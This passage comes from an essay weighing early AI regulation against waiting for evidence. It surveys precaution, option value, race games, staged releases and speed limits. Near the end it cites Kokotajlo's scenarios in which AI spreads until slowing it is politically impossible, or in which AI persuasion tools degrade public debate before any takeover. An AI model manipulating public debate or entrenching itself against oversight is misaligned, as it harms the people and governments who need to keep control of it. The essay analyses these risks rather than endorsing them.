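The historical examples are weaker than they look, because the warnings about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change all turned out to be right. But Casper and colleagues' main proposal does not depend on these examples. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is process. They accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

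They list fifteen such measures, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, commissioning outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union fully met nine of the fifteen in February 2025, while the United States and Britain each fully met one. They call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible" because the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. This argument is convincing for registration, but less so for outside assessments, which require skilled staff and access to commercial secrets.

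Incident reports would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have records of small ones, and a reporting rule would create a similar record of small AI failures. Extrapolating from small failures to an extinction would still be guesswork, but regulators would have measured frequencies for the harms in between.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is far more worried about extinction than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but expects that looser standards of evidence would sooner produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI rules. Scientists took roughly eighty years to agree on the warming effect of carbon dioxide after Svante Arrhenius estimated it in 1896, and AI research moves too fast to wait that long. A METR trial found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed programmers slightly, but METR's attempt to study the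 tools of late 2025 broke down because participants were so reluctant to work without AI that they dropped out or changed their tasks. Cotra still thinks that scientists could agree in time to support serious technical standards.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection holds against measures with large downsides. A 10 percent forecast that its author cannot explain is too weak a basis for a halt, particularly when a halt would itself sacrifice a lot. The objection is much weaker against preparation or light process rules, and they hardly claim otherwise, since they want governments to adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. They are also objecting to forecasts of extinction, not of transformative AI in general, and they consider forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects useful if the forecasters define the outcome properly. Casper and colleagues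 establish that waiting for evidence is a poor plan when nobody has to produce any, but not that governments should impose substantive rules before the evidence arrives.

### Transformative, at the speed of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical about extinction forecasts, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) they call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology, and so to set the pace of society's transformation. They think that AI company leaders who predict a century of progress in a few years ignore these bottlenecks, as do industry critics who concentrate on slowing the technology down.

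This is a smaller change of view than it may appear. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor already counted electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". So by "transformative" they may mean something smaller than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. The test predates METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic, but that finding concerned well-defined tasks, so the two results are compatible. They plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

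If institutions do determine how quickly AI takes effect, governments will have more time between the first capable systems and the largest effects on employment, and late action will be less disastrous than in the simple table. But governments would also have reason to start early, because reforming slow institutions takes a long time. Kapoor and colleagues want serious institutional reform and say that resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm from AI, is the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make any policy that depends on keeping them from people who would misuse them less effective. Slow institutions offer less protection against harms that do not depend on wide adoption, such as an engineered pathogen.

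### Which precautionary principle the argument needs

Arguments about acting before the evidence is complete often end in an appeal to the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, uncertainty is not a good enough reason to postpone protection. A well-known example is the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which states that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form requires whoever wants to do the risky thing to show that it is safe before proceeding.

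Supporters of early action sometimes shift from the weak form of the argument to the strong form. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues for the weak form, that people sometimes need to take steps against a bad outcome that may never happen. It also argues for the strong form, which would prohibit much more, by calling for a ban on deploying any advanced AI that is not "verifiably aligned", meaning confirmed to act as people intend.

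The asymmetric-payoff argument relies only on the weak form of the precautionary principle. Its supporters have to show that uncertainty doesn't justify waiting, but they still need the threshold calculation because the weak form covers only "cost-effective" measures. The strong form makes that calculation unnecessary, because it keeps a technology off the market until it is proven safe, however much people lose from the ban. Governments apply something like it to new medicines, which companies must test before selling. It works less well for a whole field of technology, because nobody can prove that a long halt is safe either. A halt might leave people exposed to a pandemic that AI would have helped to stop, so a regulator who applied the strong form consistently would have to forbid both the technology and the halt.

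Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict development. Supporters of a halt who rely on the asymmetry of payoffs must therefore defend a probability above a high threshold or make a different argument, for example that developers have no right to impose a risk of death on people who never agreed to it.

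## What acting too early can cost

Most of the values given so far for *C*, the cost of a measure, were invented, and *C* covers several very different losses. Early rules can miss their target, outlast their purpose, delay benefits or cause a country to lose its lead over a rival. These losses come mainly from regulating and halting, rather than from preparing.

### Rules that miss their target

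A legislature that regulates a technology while it is still changing must guess what form it will take. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. American record companies feared that digital recorders would let people make perfect copies of copies. Congress required the recorders to block such copying and imposed a levy on recorders and blank media to compensate the music industry. But the Act applied to devices designed mainly for recording audio, which left out personal computers. By the end of the decade people were copying music on computers and sharing it online, and in 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not cover an early portable MP3 player.

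Winter and Bullock contrast the Act with the American government's light regulation of the early internet, which they think has held up better. These two selected examples illustrate how a rule can fail even when everyone follows it, but they can't establish how often early rules fail.

California nearly enacted a rule with a similar weakness. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Its final version covered a new model only if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed about as well as leading American models. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, and V3's training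 used only about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold for computing operations.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that it was meant for the newest and most capable models, and V3 only matched the abilities of models that other companies had already released. That reply works if the main danger comes from unfamiliar abilities, but not if it comes from a known one, such as helping someone design a pathogen, which is no safer in a model that cost $5 million. The bill would have let a state agency revise the limit on operations starting in 2027, but not lower the $100 million minimum.

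A misdirected rule costs just as much but prevents less harm. If a change in the technology removed nine-tenths of the benefit of the measure that costs 5 and prevents half of a loss of 100, the probability of loss needed to justify the measure would rise from 10 to 100 percent. A government testing team can also prepare for the wrong danger, but its director can reassign it without asking a legislature.

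### Rules that persist

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gives the best-known argument against regulating early. Ball argues that "regulation invites path dependency", so a rule written before anyone understands AI could commit society to a bad arrangement that is hard to leave. Ball makes this argument despite expecting very capable AI. In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 percent.

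Ball's main example concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. Suppose AI makes one company worth $50 trillion. Open models might then be an important check on its power, but rules that legislators wrote years earlier to prevent rogue AI might have made them impractical to release. The legislators would have helped create a danger they had not considered. Ball concedes that open models may turn out to be terrible, and argues that nobody yet knows enough about the economics of AI to decide. Ball thinks governments can take small steps now but not large ones. Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported its narrower successor, SB 53, after new models showed stronger reasoning.

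Winter and Bullock also think that regulation is harder to undo than people expect, though neither they nor Ball estimates how long bad rules usually last. The threshold for acting depends heavily on that length. Suppose a rule costs 1 a year and would prevent half of a loss of 100. If legislators repeal it three years after a false alarm, it costs 3 and its threshold is 6 percent. If it stays in force for twenty years, the threshold is 40 percent.

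The weakness in Ball's argument is that doing nothing can also lock society into a bad arrangement. A company worth $50 trillion would be much harder to regulate than when it was smaller, and it could pay for a lot of lobbying. Lock-in is therefore a reason to prefer rules that legislators can easily change, rather than a general reason to wait.

### What happened to nuclear power

Opponents of early AI rules often point to nuclear power. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare, but they accept much of the comparison. They write that overregulation arguably had disastrous consequences, and that air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheaper nuclear power would have saved. This combines two claims, that losing nuclear power was harmful and that regulation caused the loss.

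There is good evidence for the first. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mostly by replacing coal. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close its reactors, and coal plants made up much of the lost output. A 2019 working paper by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The German case is the closest of these to a halt, and it shows that precaution can kill people. It differs from a halt to AI in that Germany gave up reactors that were already working.

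The evidence on whether regulation raised the cost of building nuclear reactors is mixed. In a 2016 paper, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus compared construction costs in seven countries. In the United States, costs roughly tripled between reactors begun in 1967 and those begun in 1972, even among plants finished before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Costs rose again for plants under construction when the accident happened and new safety requirements followed. But costs rose much less in France and fell in South Korea, although both countries regulate reactor safety. Critics have questioned the Korean figures.

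A 2020 study of American nuclear plants by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that indirect costs such as engineering and site supervision accounted for 72 percent of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules were one of several causes, along with falling productivity on building sites. Regulation may still have contributed to the indirect costs, since a rule that changes halfway through construction creates a lot of extra engineering and supervision. Demand mattered too. American electricity use had grown by about 7 percent a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew less than half as fast afterwards. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 to 1978, the years just before the Three Mile Island accident.

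Regulation probably made American nuclear power more expensive, but these studies do not show that it was the main cause of the decline. The example is also a poor test of acting too early, because American regulators added many of the costly requirements in the 1970s, when dozens of reactors were already running or under construction. It is better evidence that safety rules can become excessive or badly managed, which could happen to AI rules at any time.

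### Benefits delayed

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who may have only months to live without surgery. An operation could add many years to the patient's life, or it could kill the patient that day. Superintelligence might likewise cure most of what kills about 170,000 people every day. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because a person who refuses to play is safe. The patient can also wait for a more skilful surgeon, and Bostrom uses a model to calculate how long to wait.

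The model counts only people who are alive today and measures their remaining years of life. Without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. A successful launch immediately lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. If the only options are to launch now or never, and *x* is the chance of failure, launching gives people more expected years when

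(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

By this measure any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

In the next version, safety research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year while people keep dying of other causes. It is best to launch when the deaths from further waiting would cancel out the extra safety. At that point the remaining risk equals

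(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate before the launch (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1 in 1,400), and *r* is the rate of safety progress. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19 percent. These are some of the best waiting times:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
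|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Fast progress keeps the wait short because the risk soon becomes small. Very slow progress often makes waiting pointless.

Some results depend on what people value. With an initial risk of 50 percent and progress of 1 percent a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. Discounting future years at 3 percent a year raises the best wait to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait drops back to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years.

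Bostrom's main practical suggestion comes from a more detailed version of his model, in which safety research speeds up once researchers can test the finished system. In one scenario AGI is five years away. Once it exists, the remaining risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the following year and 5 percent for the next five. The best pause lasts nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent. If developers can also shorten the period before AGI, it is often best in the model to do so. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Halting now may therefore lead to as many deaths per year as halting later, while improving safety less.

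Unlike the losses from an ordinary false alarm, the losses in this model arise only if superintelligence would have arrived and worked as intended. If it was decades away, a brief halt today might delay useful products but would hardly change when people get a cure for ageing. Simple payoff tables hide this difference by putting safe and dangerous arrivals in the same column.

The model also overstates how many people die during short delays. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent, implies about 200 million deaths a year. The real figure is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, because much of the world's population is young. With the real rate in the formula, the risk level at which it is best to launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. For an initial risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

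Most of Bostrom's critics object to counting only people alive today. A reader of the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the basic model assuming people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In the same example, the wait increased from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy was still 1,008 years, and the risk at launch was only about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic results grew by at least four years, so in this model even a modest concern for people not yet born removes the case for rushing.

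Bostrom replied on the forum that the view is only one part of a sensible morality, though governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this defence too convenient from someone who chose to publish the calculation for existing people first. Haggstrom also argues that the model ignores what existing people want. Most would be appalled to be offered a thousand-year life in return for a substantial risk that everyone dies, and Haggstrom thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

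Like the opposing wager, Bostrom's is mainly an argument against halts and heavy regulation. He notes that taxes on data centres and limits on chip exports could also slow development, even when governments adopt them for other reasons.

### Ground lost to rivals

The most common objection to a halt is that other countries would carry on. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

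In their game, two countries each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a country faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which is a disaster for both. A safe win is worth 1. A country that loses to a safe rival receives 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the winner takes everything. When its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too if it thinks losing control would cost more than

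*W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

In this formula, *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), *B* measures the boost from racing, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. A second formula gives the higher cost at which a country would pause even if its rival raced. The table applies both formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the stronger country usually wins. The clear leader in the last column has an 88 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice.

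| Cost of losing control (a safe win is worth 1) | Evenly matched countries | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 3 | Each pauses only if the other does | Leader pauses, rival races |
| 5 | Each pauses only if the other does | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Critics of a moratorium usually have the first row in mind, where each country fears defeat about as much as disaster. In the middle rows, evenly matched countries would both rather pause, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on trust and on whether each can check what the other is doing. In the second row, a leader that pauses alone lowers its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, which it accepts because the chance of disaster falls from 15 to about 6 percent.

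Pausing is easier to justify when winning matters less. For evenly matched countries, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 reduces the cost at which each will match the other's pause from about 1.6 to 0.8. Greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable has a similar effect.

Roussel and colleagues show that racing isn't always in a country's own interest, but moratoriums fare better in their game than they would in the real world. In the game, a country that pauses can still win with a perfectly safe system, so "pausing" is closer to slow, careful development than to stopping. The game also leaves out any harm from the delay itself. Each country moves only once and both agree on how bad a disaster would be, whereas real governments would have to monitor each other for years and might disagree about the danger.

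Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but much of their evidence comes from polls, summits and official actions in 2023 and 2024. One of those actions was President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Bostrom thinks a leading developer could reasonably spend its lead on extra safety work, since the pause would end on its own when a competitor caught up. But leads are only a few months, so this would allow little delay. A longer halt would need an agreement between countries and a way to detect cheating. National regulation also risks shrinking a country's lead, though less severely, if it slows domestic developers more than foreign ones, while preparation doesn't reduce the lead at all.

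### Losses that leave no trace

RAND's researchers warned that it is easy to overlook the products that companies never develop because of a rule. A large loss of this kind leaves as little evidence as a small one, and the records would look the same if the products had been going to fail anyway. We therefore cannot infer from missing evidence that the losses are huge, as critics of regulation sometimes do. Supporters of regulation have the same difficulty when they claim credit for preventing disasters that never happened.

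Researchers can estimate hidden losses if they have a point of comparison. Economists estimated the deaths from Germany's reactor closures by modeling how much coal the country would have burned had the reactors stayed open. For AI rules, researchers could compare firms just above and just below a size threshold, or measure how much later products launch in places with stricter laws. A worldwide halt could cause the largest losses, but they would be the hardest to estimate because no country would be left to compare against.

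Policymakers can at least check whether the hidden costs would change their decision. Suppose a regulation has visible costs of 5 and hidden costs of 0 to 20, and would prevent half of a loss of 100. Adopting it is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss exceeds a threshold between 10 and 50 percent, depending on the hidden costs, so a forecast of 20 percent doesn't settle the decision. If preparing is equally effective but has visible costs of 1 and hidden costs of at most 1, its threshold is between 2 and 4 percent, and a 20 percent forecast justifies it whatever the hidden costs are.

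## Waiting, learning and changes that cannot be undone

The threshold formula compares acting now with never acting. But a government that rejects a measure this year can usually adopt it next year, when it may know more. Economists call the value of keeping that choice open *option value*.

The idea comes from two papers on conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people can develop now or later but cannot restore, and concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict development somewhat. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry found that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

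Suppose that building on a forest will be worth 100, and that leaving it standing will turn out to be worth either 160 or 20, with equal odds. Leaving it standing is worth 90 on average, so a planner who has to decide today will build. A planner who can wait to find out the forest's value will build only if it is 20, and so will end up with either 160 or 100, an average of 130. The option value is the average gain from being able to wait, or 130 − 100 = 30. Waiting is worthwhile if the losses from delay are smaller than that.

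Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves that this difference is never negative. He also shows that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck derived the same quantity in a different way in their 1994 book on investment. They consider a firm that must decide whether to build a factory before it knows what price its product will fetch. If the firm builds early, it gives up the chance to wait and see, and it should count that loss as part of the factory's cost.

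Option value exists only if the future is uncertain, the choice is hard to reverse and the decision maker will learn something by waiting. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the uncertainty. Option value can also be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

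### Two kinds of irreversibility

Opponents of early regulation can compare a new rule to the factory, since firms cannot recover what they spend on compliance and legislatures rarely repeal rules quickly. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so supporters can compare the spread of AI to the loss of the forest. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the more ordinary example of schools that may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning.

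Environmental economists face the same problem. Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023), in *Uncertainty Over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, explain that the unrecoverable costs of cutting emissions favour waiting, while lasting damage favours acting early, so the combined effect is ambiguous. The economist Charles Sims reports that the effect of unrecoverable costs is often larger in environmental policy. That result may not apply to AI, where some of the feared losses are sudden and permanent.

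In Basei and colleagues' model, a government can pay once for a permanent cut in emissions. It doesn't know whether the damage from each unit of pollution is trending up or down, but it learns by watching. It should act once the probability of an upward trend passes a certain level, which is always below 100% and increases the longer the government has watched. Random swings in the damage delay action on average, while steeper possible trends lead the government to act earlier.

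### A two-period example

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a loss of 100, and a measure that costs 20 would prevent 80 percent of the loss if the government adopted it now. The action threshold is 20/80, or 25 percent, so the 30 percent risk is high enough to justify the measure. If the government waits until it knows whether the danger is real, it pays for the measure only if it is needed, but the measure may no longer work as well.

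| Choice | Calculation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 + 0.3 × 20 | 26 |
| Wait, and late action is 80% effective | 0.3 × (20 + 20) | 12 |
| Wait, and late action is 20% effective | 0.3 × (20 + 80) | 30 |
| Never act | 0.3 × 100 | 30 |

Waiting is the best choice if late action works as well as early action, but a poor one if late action is only 20 percent effective. Waiting and acting early break even when late action is about 33 percent effective. A measure can therefore pass the simple threshold and still be worth postponing.

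If *e*′ is the effectiveness of late action, acting now is better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × (*e* − *e*′) × *L*

The left side is the expected waste from a false alarm, and the right side is the extra harm that waiting would allow. At a probability of 30 percent, acting now on a measure costing 20 is the better choice only if delay would reduce its effectiveness by more than about 47 percentage points. The threshold is about 23 points for a measure costing 10 and just over 2 for one costing 1. So the case for waiting is much stronger for expensive measures than for cheap ones.

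It also depends on whether the government can undo the measure. If repealing it after a false alarm would recover half of the 20, the expected total from acting now would fall from 26 to 19. Late action would then have to be at least 57 percent effective, rather than 33 percent, for waiting to be as good. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, could have a similar effect.

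The example makes waiting look better than it usually is, because in it the government learns the whole truth before any harm occurs. Economists who model AI regulation disagree about how anyone would learn it.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn simply because time passes. In their model, a new technology grows more productive faster than the old one, and any sector of the economy can adopt it. There is some chance that it will cause a disaster, and some of the sectors using it by then will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds

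*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the loss from being stuck with it)

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the illustration, these start at 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

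Perhaps surprisingly, the model implies that a better technology should spread more slowly, because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a few years' delay matters less by comparison.

The second effect is large in this example. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year. A permanent loss that starts at one unit a year and grows with the technology is worth about 71 units today if growth is 2.6 percent, and 500 if growth is 3.8 percent. The 60-year figure depends heavily on a growth rate close to the discount rate, which makes it unreliable as a forecast. The result reverses if the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, in which case faster growth justifies faster adoption.

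In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They acknowledge that their model leaves out the possibility that early adoption teaches people about the dangers.

### Learning by deploying

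Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. In his two-period model, people discover whether AI is harmful only by using it, and the more widely they use it in the first period, the more likely they are to find out. Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that it also does damage of 4 in each period if AI is harmful, and that both periods count equally. The best amount of use in the first period is then as follows:

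| Chance that AI is harmful | Nobody can learn | People learn by using it and can stop | People learn by using it but cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Full | 67% |
| 27% | None | Full | 45% |
| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

(These figures come from the model's payoff equations, because some of the formulas in the January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

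If people can stop using AI, experimenting is worthwhile even when the odds are somewhat unfavourable. At a 35 percent chance of harm, first-period use loses 0.4 on average, but it reveals whether second-period use would be safe, and that information is worth 0.65. If people cannot stop, those who start out optimistic should hold back a little, while those who start out mildly pessimistic should try some AI rather than none.

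The alternative is for researchers to discover harms without releasing the product, which Gans calls "lab learning". This works for drugs and building materials, but is less reliable when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still do damage once it is widely used.

This is a good argument against delaying AI products whose harms are gradual and visible, but it applies poorly to catastrophes, where the first clear sign of harm could be the disaster itself. Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and notes that fears of catastrophe mostly concern more advanced systems.

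*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a way to learn from real users without exposing everyone to a new system. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release the system immediately or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator either approves a wider release or requires the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome for society. Taxes on harm generally do not, because a tax influences developers only to the extent that they expect to cause harm, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are.

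Much depends on how informative a small test is. In the model, the chance that a test is informative is *s* raised to the power *α*, where *s* is the test's size as a share of the size that would guarantee an answer, and *α* is between 0 and 1. A test at 1 percent of that size has a 63 percent chance of being informative if *α* is 0.1, but only 10 percent if *α* is 0.5. Even an informative test leaves some uncertainty, because long-run effects can differ from short-run ones.

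Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented the idea, people often thought it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about the risks to society. They now point to Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only a restricted group access to its Claude Mythos model. Financial regulators have more experience with this method. Since Britain introduced a "regulatory sandbox" for financial products in 2015, more than 50 regulators have adopted one.

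### A speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that society gains more the further it scales, or bad, so that society loses more. People learn which it is both as time passes and as the technology scales. Time and scale can also interact. For example, a side effect might show up only at a large scale and after several years.

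The firm knows at least as much as the regulator. It is also more eager to scale than the regulator is, because it bears less than its share of the harm or captures more than its share of the gain. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned, and may not know how eager the firm is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose that the regulator use only its own information to work out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in charge, then forbid the firm from going faster. They call this an adaptive speed limit because it changes with the evidence. The firm can scale further after reassuring results, but alarming ones can stop it from scaling.

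Their first theorem is that no other combination of caps and taxes gives society a better worst-case result. To see why, suppose the firm has no extra information and always scales up to the limit. Society then does exactly as well as if the regulator had run the technology. If the firm goes slower, it must have seen a reason for caution or want to keep its options open. A reason strong enough to slow an overeager firm also justifies going slower for society's sake, so society does at least as well as before.

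The second theorem concerns whether the regulator would stick to the policy. Other policies can match its worst-case guarantee, but at some point the regulator would want to replace them with one that was never worse and sometimes better. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with the best guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace in this way. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change can alter its behaviour to influence the new ones.

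Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out the extra time a slower pace would give people to develop defences, though they explain how to add it without changing the main results. They also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their model has only one firm, so no rival can overtake it.

The theorems also help the asymmetric-payoff argument less than they seem to. They protect the regulator against ignorance about the firm, but not against a bad estimate of the danger. A regulator who thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the technology is bad and one who thinks the chance is 1 in 5 could set very different limits, and the theorems would justify both. Choosing between those limits still requires an estimate of the same disputed probability.

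Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training more powerful systems was premature in hindsight, because stronger models have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a lot. The lack of significant harm doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking, but a pause would have delayed some of that learning, which supporters of the letter tended to overlook.

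### Whether decisive evidence would arrive in time

Waiting is useful only if the evidence arrives early enough for people to act on it. Every measure has a *lead time* between the decision to adopt it and the date it starts to work. If a law takes three years to have an effect, a warning two years before the harm is too late. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The Act became law in August 2024, and its first duties for general-purpose models applied a year later.

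A given lead time is a bigger problem when AI advances faster. If AI advances at twice its earlier pace, as METR found for well-defined tasks at Anthropic, a three-year delay covers what used to be six years of progress. People may also learn too slowly while they wait. With the numbers in Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, five years without a disaster would lower the estimated probability that the technology is disastrous from 20 percent to only about 16 percent.

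The last useful moment to act may come well before the disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo makes this point in his essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*. In one of his scenarios, AI spreads gradually through the economy and makes so much money that slowing it down becomes politically impossible, years before it becomes dangerous. In another, AI persuasion tools damage public debate so badly that governments can no longer take the risk seriously.

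A commenter replied that there is no single point of no return, because it depends on what people are able to do, and those who can do less have to act earlier. Kokotajlo agreed. Policymakers would therefore need to consider the last useful date for each measure separately. For example, it may already be late to start training a large corps of government evaluators, but still early to require companies to report incidents.

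Even strong evidence might not prompt anyone to act. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, describes a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. AI has no equivalent, so he expected experts to go on calling AGI distant until it was very close.

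Yudkowsky also gives examples of experts who failed to see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. These examples show that even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge how near it is. But they are selected examples, and it would be just as easy to list breakthroughs that experts expected too soon.

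The AI researcher Katja Grace replied in a 2021 essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, that people often respond to danger without an alarm, acting on growing evidence and on what others tell them. Events since then partly support Grace. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement made worrying about AI much more respectable, as an alarm would. But it did not say how close the danger was or what anyone should do, and experts still disagree about both.

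Waiting can make sense even if a timely warning is not certain. In the two-period example, suppose that late action is 50 percent effective if a warning comes in time, and that the government suffers the whole loss if it doesn't. Waiting is then better than spending 20 now if the chance of a timely warning is above 44 percent. For a measure that costs 1 and prevents 20 percent of the loss whenever it starts, waiting is better only if that chance is above 88 percent. Few people who have followed the disputes over AI forecasts would be that confident of a timely warning, so a government that postpones the expensive measure still has good reason to prepare in the meantime.

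## Measures meant to be cheap if the alarm is false

Preparing is a third choice, alongside acting now and waiting. Take the two-period example again, with its 30 percent chance of a loss of 100 and its measure costing 20. Suppose the government can pay 2 now, say to hire staff and draft rules, so that late action stays 80 percent effective, like early action. It then pays the 20 only if the danger turns out to be real, and its expected total is

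2 + 0.3 × (20 + 20) = 14

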